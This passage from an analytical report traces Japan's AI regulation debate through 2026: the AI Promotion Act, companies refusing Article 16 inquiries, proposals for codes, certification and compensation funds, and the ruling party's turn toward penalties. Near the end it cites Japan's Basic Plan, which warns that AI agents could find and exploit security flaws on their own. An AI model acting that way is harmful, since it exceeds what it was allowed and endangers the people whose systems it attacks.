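This is the most direct evidence on Okada's June argument, and it goes against part of it. He had expected both companies and officials to be less defensive without the threat of penalties, but some companies evidently felt free not to answer at all, even though Article 7 of the Act requires them to cooperate. However, the Cabinet Office contacted OpenAI within a week of Sora 2's release, without first having to prove that anyone had broken the law. Okada had hoped for this kind of early intervention, but it doesn't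 prove that the lack of penalties made the difference, since officials who can impose fines can also send polite requests.

### Okada on the working group

On 26 June 2026 the Expert Panel decided to set up a working group on the legal framework for AI. The Cabinet Office's minutes do not list Okada among those present, but he is one of the working group's seven members. The group first met on 28 October. Shiozaki, by then a state minister at the Cabinet Office, opened the meeting and said that a flat debate about whether to tighten or loosen regulation was no longer enough.

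Nihon Jiji Shimbun, citing the official summary, reported that one member said Article 16 works in some places and not in others. It also reported a suggestion that some disclosure might now need hard law. Another comment was that Article 16 assumes someone's rights have already been infringed, so it is uncertain whether the state can demand a report when there is only a danger of harm. Waiting for an infringement may be too late if a model could help someone plan a cyberattack.

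Another remark showed a limit of sectoral laws, which mostly regulate the point of use and so leave the development and testing of a model without rules. Reviewing medical or traffic law, as Okada had recommended, would not fill that gap.

The plan that officials presented on 11 November sorts AI by performance and type of risk. They see a strong need for hard law only where high-performance AI involves certain specified risks, and would leave everything else to existing law and guidelines. Their approach follows the same logic as Okada's advice in September 2025 to separate the areas that suit legislation from those that don't, but the plan is an official draft and there is no sign that he wrote it.

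The later outline's approach to penalties also keeps part of the June argument. The penalties would be "indirect", punishing only a refusal to comply with the state's demands. An official could therefore still ask about a grey area without accusing anyone of a crime, but the company would have to answer.

The summary of the first meeting does not name the speakers. The method that identifies the June 2025 speaker does not work here because the group includes another practising lawyer, Keiji Tonomura, and two law professors, Naoto Ikegai and the chair, George Shishido. A legal argument could have come from Okada or any of these three, so the published remarks do not show whether Okada supports the new penalties.

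## The case for stricter statutory rules

Japanese lawyers and scholars argued for binding AI rules well before the government outlined penalties in November 2026. Their proposals range from clearer law on car accidents to a national AI commission, and some of these authors also defend the AI Promotion Act. Okada's 2023 paper and his remarks to government councils address many of the same problems, although he was not replying to their work.

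### Clear rules as a help to business

Hiroyuki Sanbe, a partner at the Tokyo law firm Atsumi & Sakai, doubts that regulation stifles innovation. In a talk to a business association in February 2023, he asked his audience to imagine that a company sold self-driving cars under existing law and one of them hit a cyclist. Nobody would know who was at fault, so the cyclist might have to sue the developer, the seller and the operator in turn. Sanbe expected the public to reject such cars and the industry to disappear.

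He also described a Japanese company that had supplied a face recognition system to British police. A court found the police's use of it unlawful. Sanbe thought that if the EU's AI Act, then only a draft, had already applied, the company would have avoided the police and might have sold its system successfully elsewhere. The example shows how a clear prohibition can keep a business from investing in the wrong product, although Sanbe was guessing about one company and the court needed no AI law to reach its decision.

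Sanbe concluded that some rules are necessary and others get in the way. He wanted Japan to choose priority fields, work out how existing law applies to AI in each, and add any missing rules. He warned that leaving this work to individual companies would take them a great deal of time. He also thought that relying on soft law alone would endanger national security and confuse businesses. He returned to the subject two years later in an interview titled *Is it true that AI regulations stifle technological innovation?* (Atsumi & Sakai, 2025), which the Asahi Shimbun newspaper published on 1 March 2025, the day after the cabinet approved the AI bill.

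Okada agrees with much of this, including the value of predictable statutes and the need to check existing law first. He has said less about accidents. His September 2025 remarks on autonomous driving were mainly about promoting it, and the minutes record nothing from him on who should pay when a self-driving car hits someone.

Japan has filled part of the gap that Sanbe described. The Road Traffic Act now allows highly automated driving under certain conditions (Yoshinaga, 2025, *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance*), and METI's April 2026 guide explains how existing civil liability law applies to AI.

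### What became of the foreign laws

In 2023 the EU, the United States and Canada all had AI bills under discussion. Sanbe favoured similar laws for Japan because they would make exports and foreign investment easier. Since then the other democracies have taken different approaches.

Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025. The United States still has no comprehensive federal AI law, according to One Asia Lawyers, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered that a task force be created to sue states whose AI laws conflict with federal policy. Some states have still passed their own laws. California's transparency law for developers of the most advanced AI took effect in January 2026, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Colorado replaced its 2024 law on high-risk AI before it took effect. The new law, which starts in January 2027, focuses on telling consumers when automated systems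 heavily influence important decisions about them.

The EU passed its AI Act in 2024, but in July 2026 it postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028. It kept the duties to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot or AI-made content, which have applied since August 2026. A company that breaks them can be fined €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The EU also banned apps that digitally undress people, and that ban has been in force since 2 December.

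These changes weaken Sanbe's argument that Japan should join a common course, because there no longer is one. His point about trade still holds for a Japanese company that sells AI in Europe, since EU law applies to it whatever Japan does. The delay also partly supports Okada's worry that detailed statutes fit badly with fast-moving technology. Europe should soon produce evidence about Okada's doubts on labels for AI-made content. Companies whose generative AI was on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to its output.

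The Council of Europe also has a binding treaty on AI, which came into force in November 2025. Japan has signed it but had not ratified it by August 2026. The treaty places duties on states, so ratifying it would affect companies only through national law.

### A code for large developers

At the Expert Panel's first meeting, on 19 September 2025, three of Okada's fellow members made proposals that could lead to binding rules. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, Naoto Ikegai, a law professor at Hitotsubashi University, wanted a specific code of conduct for developers of foundation models that meet certain criteria. It would draw on the EU's code and on the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of international principles that the G7 agreed under Japan's leadership.

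The government could write such a code under Article 13 of the AI Promotion Act without a new statute, but developers could ignore it. In the EU, the code explains how to meet duties that the AI Act already imposes. Ikegai recommended a similar form of co-regulation, combining copyright law with a law that sets out the responsibilities of businesses, such as the AI Promotion Act. Since the Japanese Act contains only general duties and no penalties, parliament would probably have to amend it to give a Japanese code comparable force.

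Okada's published views are close to Ikegai's on this point. In 2023 he was probably the speaker who named Japan's digital platform law, another case of co-regulation, as a possible model. The minutes do not record his view of a code for large developers.

The Cabinet Office has tried a milder method for intellectual property. Its draft code on transparency and the protection of creative work in generative AI, published in December 2025, asks companies to follow its principles or explain why they don't. According to One Asia Lawyers, the final version had not appeared by August 2026. The code would serve Okada's aim of more transparency, but without a statute a company could refuse both to comply and to explain.

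### Certificates and compensation

At the same meeting, Shinnosuke Fukuoka, a partner at the law firm Nishimura & Asahi, suggested discussing third-party certification to make AI safer and more reliable. Companies can already have their AI management systems certified voluntarily, and Japan's first accredited certifier of these systems began work in January 2026. But this certificate covers how a company manages AI and does not guarantee that a particular product is safe. The government would need a statute to stop companies from selling uncertified medical or care robots, for example.

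Fukuoka also wanted the government to consider a compensation fund. If a care robot dropped an elderly man and its developer, manufacturer and operator blamed one another, a fund could pay him without waiting for a court to decide who was at fault. AI companies could set up a fund voluntarily, but requiring every company to contribute would take a statute.

Okada's 2023 idea of linking a company's liability to the quality of its governance could encourage companies to be careful, but it wouldn't help the injured man if everyone had been careful. Okada's reported remarks to the panel do not address certification or a fund for accidents.

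Fumio Shimpo, a law professor at Keio University, has proposed a more complete system. In *AI規正論* (新保), an article in a journal of the communications ministry, he recommends technical standards that companies would in practice have to meet, a Japanese scheme for checking that they do, and an AI commission. A statute would provide the legal basis, but companies would keep some freedom in how they comply. Shimpo hopes to move Japan away from its repeated experiments with soft law without provoking the usual resistance to hard law.

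His plan would answer several of the questions Okada asked in 2023, including how to use technical standards and how to enforce a rule. But it would be expensive for small companies, and a Japanese certificate would do little to help exporters if other countries didn't recognise it.

### Protecting teenagers before the evidence is complete

Yuko Harayama, who heads a Tokyo centre that supports the international expert network GPAI, told the panel that protecting vulnerable people is an important government task. She was especially concerned about teenagers, whose minds and emotions are still developing, and about dependence on AI and social isolation. Because some effects may be irreversible, she wanted action before they became visible. She also wanted companies to build safety into their products from the start.

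Harayama did not name a specific rule. Schools could teach pupils about the risks and companies could design safer chatbots without a new law, but a compulsory age limit or a ban on certain features would need a statute.

Her argument seriously challenges the policy of waiting for proof. Okada told the same meeting that it is not necessarily bad for law to lag behind technology. Such a delay is easier to accept when a company can later pay for the harm, as with an unlicensed picture, than when a 13-year-old has spent several years depending on a chatbot instead of making friends. Early rules can also be mistaken, and might take a useful service away from a lonely child. The minutes contain no reply from Okada on this point.

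### Enforce existing law first

Susumu Hirano, a law professor at Chuo University, was a member of the study group whose report led to the Act. In an interview, Science Portal's *The AI Act [Part 1]* (2026), he recalls that some of his students failed AI job interviews without knowing why, and some of them thought they could do nothing about it. Hirano worries about software that, for example, rejects everyone with a career gap of more than six months, including a woman who took time off to have a baby.

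Hirano's slides, *AI法案とAI制度研究会* (平野, 2025), give two American examples of government decisions made using software. In Houston, a school district used software to rate its teachers and dismissed some with the lowest scores. The vendor kept the code secret, so the teachers could not check their results, and a federal court saw this as a due process problem. In Michigan, a system for finding fraud in unemployment claims was wrong in 93% of cases, according to Hirano.

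Even so, he does not call for strict AI legislation immediately. He describes the AI Promotion Act as "semi-hard law", between a statute with sanctions and mere guidance. He argues that lawmakers need facts to justify a regulatory statute and that many AI risks are still speculative. In his view, the government should therefore enforce existing laws properly, which will reveal any gaps, and then amend the laws for particular industries if necessary. He compares the Act to Japan's Equal Employment Opportunity Act, which began without strict regulation and later became a regulatory law.

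This is very close to Okada's method of looking for gaps before legislating, but Hirano's students show its weakness, because someone who doesn't know why a machine rejected them is unlikely to bring the case that would reveal a gap. Okada's argument for transparency in copyright, if extended to jobs, would support a duty to explain automated decisions even before there is much evidence of harm, but he doesn't extend it this way in his 2023 paper or his reported panel remarks.

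Hirano also reports that critics in parliament called the Act's duties on business too weak. Despite the stronger wording of Article 7, the government told parliament that businesses' duty to cooperate was only a duty to make an effort and was not legally enforceable.

### Uncertainty under the present Act

Keita Nakayama of Waseda University argues for clearer duties in *AI技術をめぐる日本の科学技術法政策の動向と本質的課題* (中山, 2025). He accepts that a law without penalties can protect Japan's competitiveness. But he argues that companies may not know what is legal or what to watch out for, and that this uncertainty could hold back innovation. He also criticises the Act for leaving open whether the developer, the business or the owner is responsible when an AI product injures someone.

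Nakayama offers no data and says only that nobody can rule out such an effect on innovation. Penalties alone would not solve the problem, because fines for breaking a vague duty would make uncertainty more expensive. Companies would need more precise duties or clearer rules on liability. Okada shares the concern about vagueness, at least in guidelines.

### What companies and citizens told researchers

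Companies are less hostile to regulation than one might expect. In early 2023 Ryo Ogawa of the University of Tokyo asked 13 of them whether AI services needed regulation and which rules would be appropriate (小川, 2024, *AI規制に対する日本の事業者と市民の考え方に関する調査から考える今後の展望*). He interviewed the technology company NEC, nine other members of an electronics industry committee, and three medical start-ups.

Six companies warned that strong legal regulation could hold back innovation, but seven supported rules proportionate to risk. Three thought that having to meet a rule could encourage new technology, and four wanted independent certification. These figures count only the companies that raised each point, so the others did not necessarily disagree. NEC supported the research and arranged the interviews with the large companies, but its staff did not attend them.

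In November 2022, Ogawa also studied twelve members of the public in four online groups of three. The participants discussed which rules were necessary, using the example of AI that helps an employer screen job applications. They regarded data protection law as a minimum. They also wanted rules for safe development, in a statute or elsewhere, but did not want the state to supervise everything in detail.

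Twelve people, all chosen for their interest in AI services, cannot represent Japan. Hirano mentions opinion polls in which many people were worried about AI, and says the Cabinet Office set up its study group in response. But someone can worry about AI without wanting a new statute, so the polls do not show how much public demand there is for one.

Ogawa concluded that the AI Guidelines for Business use soft law for some matters that need hard law. The companies' answers suggest that these matters are banning clearly improper uses and requiring proper management of risky systems. This fits Okada's balance of hard and soft law and supports his view that suitable regulation can benefit business.

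Kyoko Yoshinaga of Keio University writes that soft law has often been enough because Japanese companies tend to follow guidelines to protect their reputation, gain government support and avoid stricter rules later. But she says the system depends on trust and the government may need stronger regulation if voluntary compliance fails. Some businesses have since refused to cooperate with investigations under Article 16, so by her test the case for binding rules is now stronger, at least for companies like these.

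### The policy shift of 2026

The ruling Liberal Democratic Party moved toward hard law in May 2026. In its *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026), a subcommittee asked the Cabinet Office to examine penalties for "bad-faith operators" that ignore requests under Article 16. The party feared that in an emergency Japan would know less than the United States, Europe or China, whose authorities have broader powers. It also wanted the government to keep examining whether companies that run especially important AI should have to report on their safety arrangements.

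The subcommittee rejected the practice of waiting for a serious accident or harm before starting work on a law. Its position is closer to Harayama's than to Hirano's. It also goes further than Okada's 2023 paper, which put the burden on whoever wants a new rule, although Okada never said that harm must occur first.

The idea of safety reports goes back to a 2024 draft law written by members of a working group in the party's AI project team. Okada had joined a working group of that team, but the white paper doesn't name the drafters, so it is not evidence that he supported the proposal. On copyright, the party's reasoning closely matches what he told the Expert Panel that April.

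On 29 June, seven members of the government's Regulatory Reform Council issued their own opinion, *成長戦略の実現に向けた AI 時代の規制・制度改革に関する意見* (落合 and colleagues, 2026). They called for "modernising" regulation, which could mean new or stronger rules where the risk justifies them. They wanted rules to set a required result and leave the method open. For instance, the law might require a delivery robot to stop safely for pedestrians without specifying its sensors.

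The council members also called for stronger enforcement and better sanctions, partly out of concern for Japanese companies. Some foreign AI services start operating in Japan before anyone has settled whether they are legal, while checking a new service against existing law can take years. Okada had also asked in 2023 how Japan could enforce rules against foreign companies. But the call for sanctions conflicts with the June 2025 remarks, probably Okada's, that penalties can make authorities too cautious.

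They came closer to Okada's view of liability, because they wanted companies that follow government AI guidelines to have some assurance about their legal position.

In July the government decided to set up a council to overhaul the legal framework for AI, according to Jiji Press's *Japan to Launch AI-Linked Reform Promotion Council* (2026). A week later the cabinet adopted its new Basic Plan. The Cabinet Office's *Japan’s Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) promises "responsible agile governance", a phrase the ruling party had also used. It combines legal measures with technical controls and better management within organisations. Its reasons include the unauthorised use of people's voices and the possibility that AI agents will find and exploit security flaws on their own.

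According to One Asia Lawyers, the plan commits the government to using Article 16 more quickly, in addition to the promise to keep reviewing the Act. Okada had asked for both in April.
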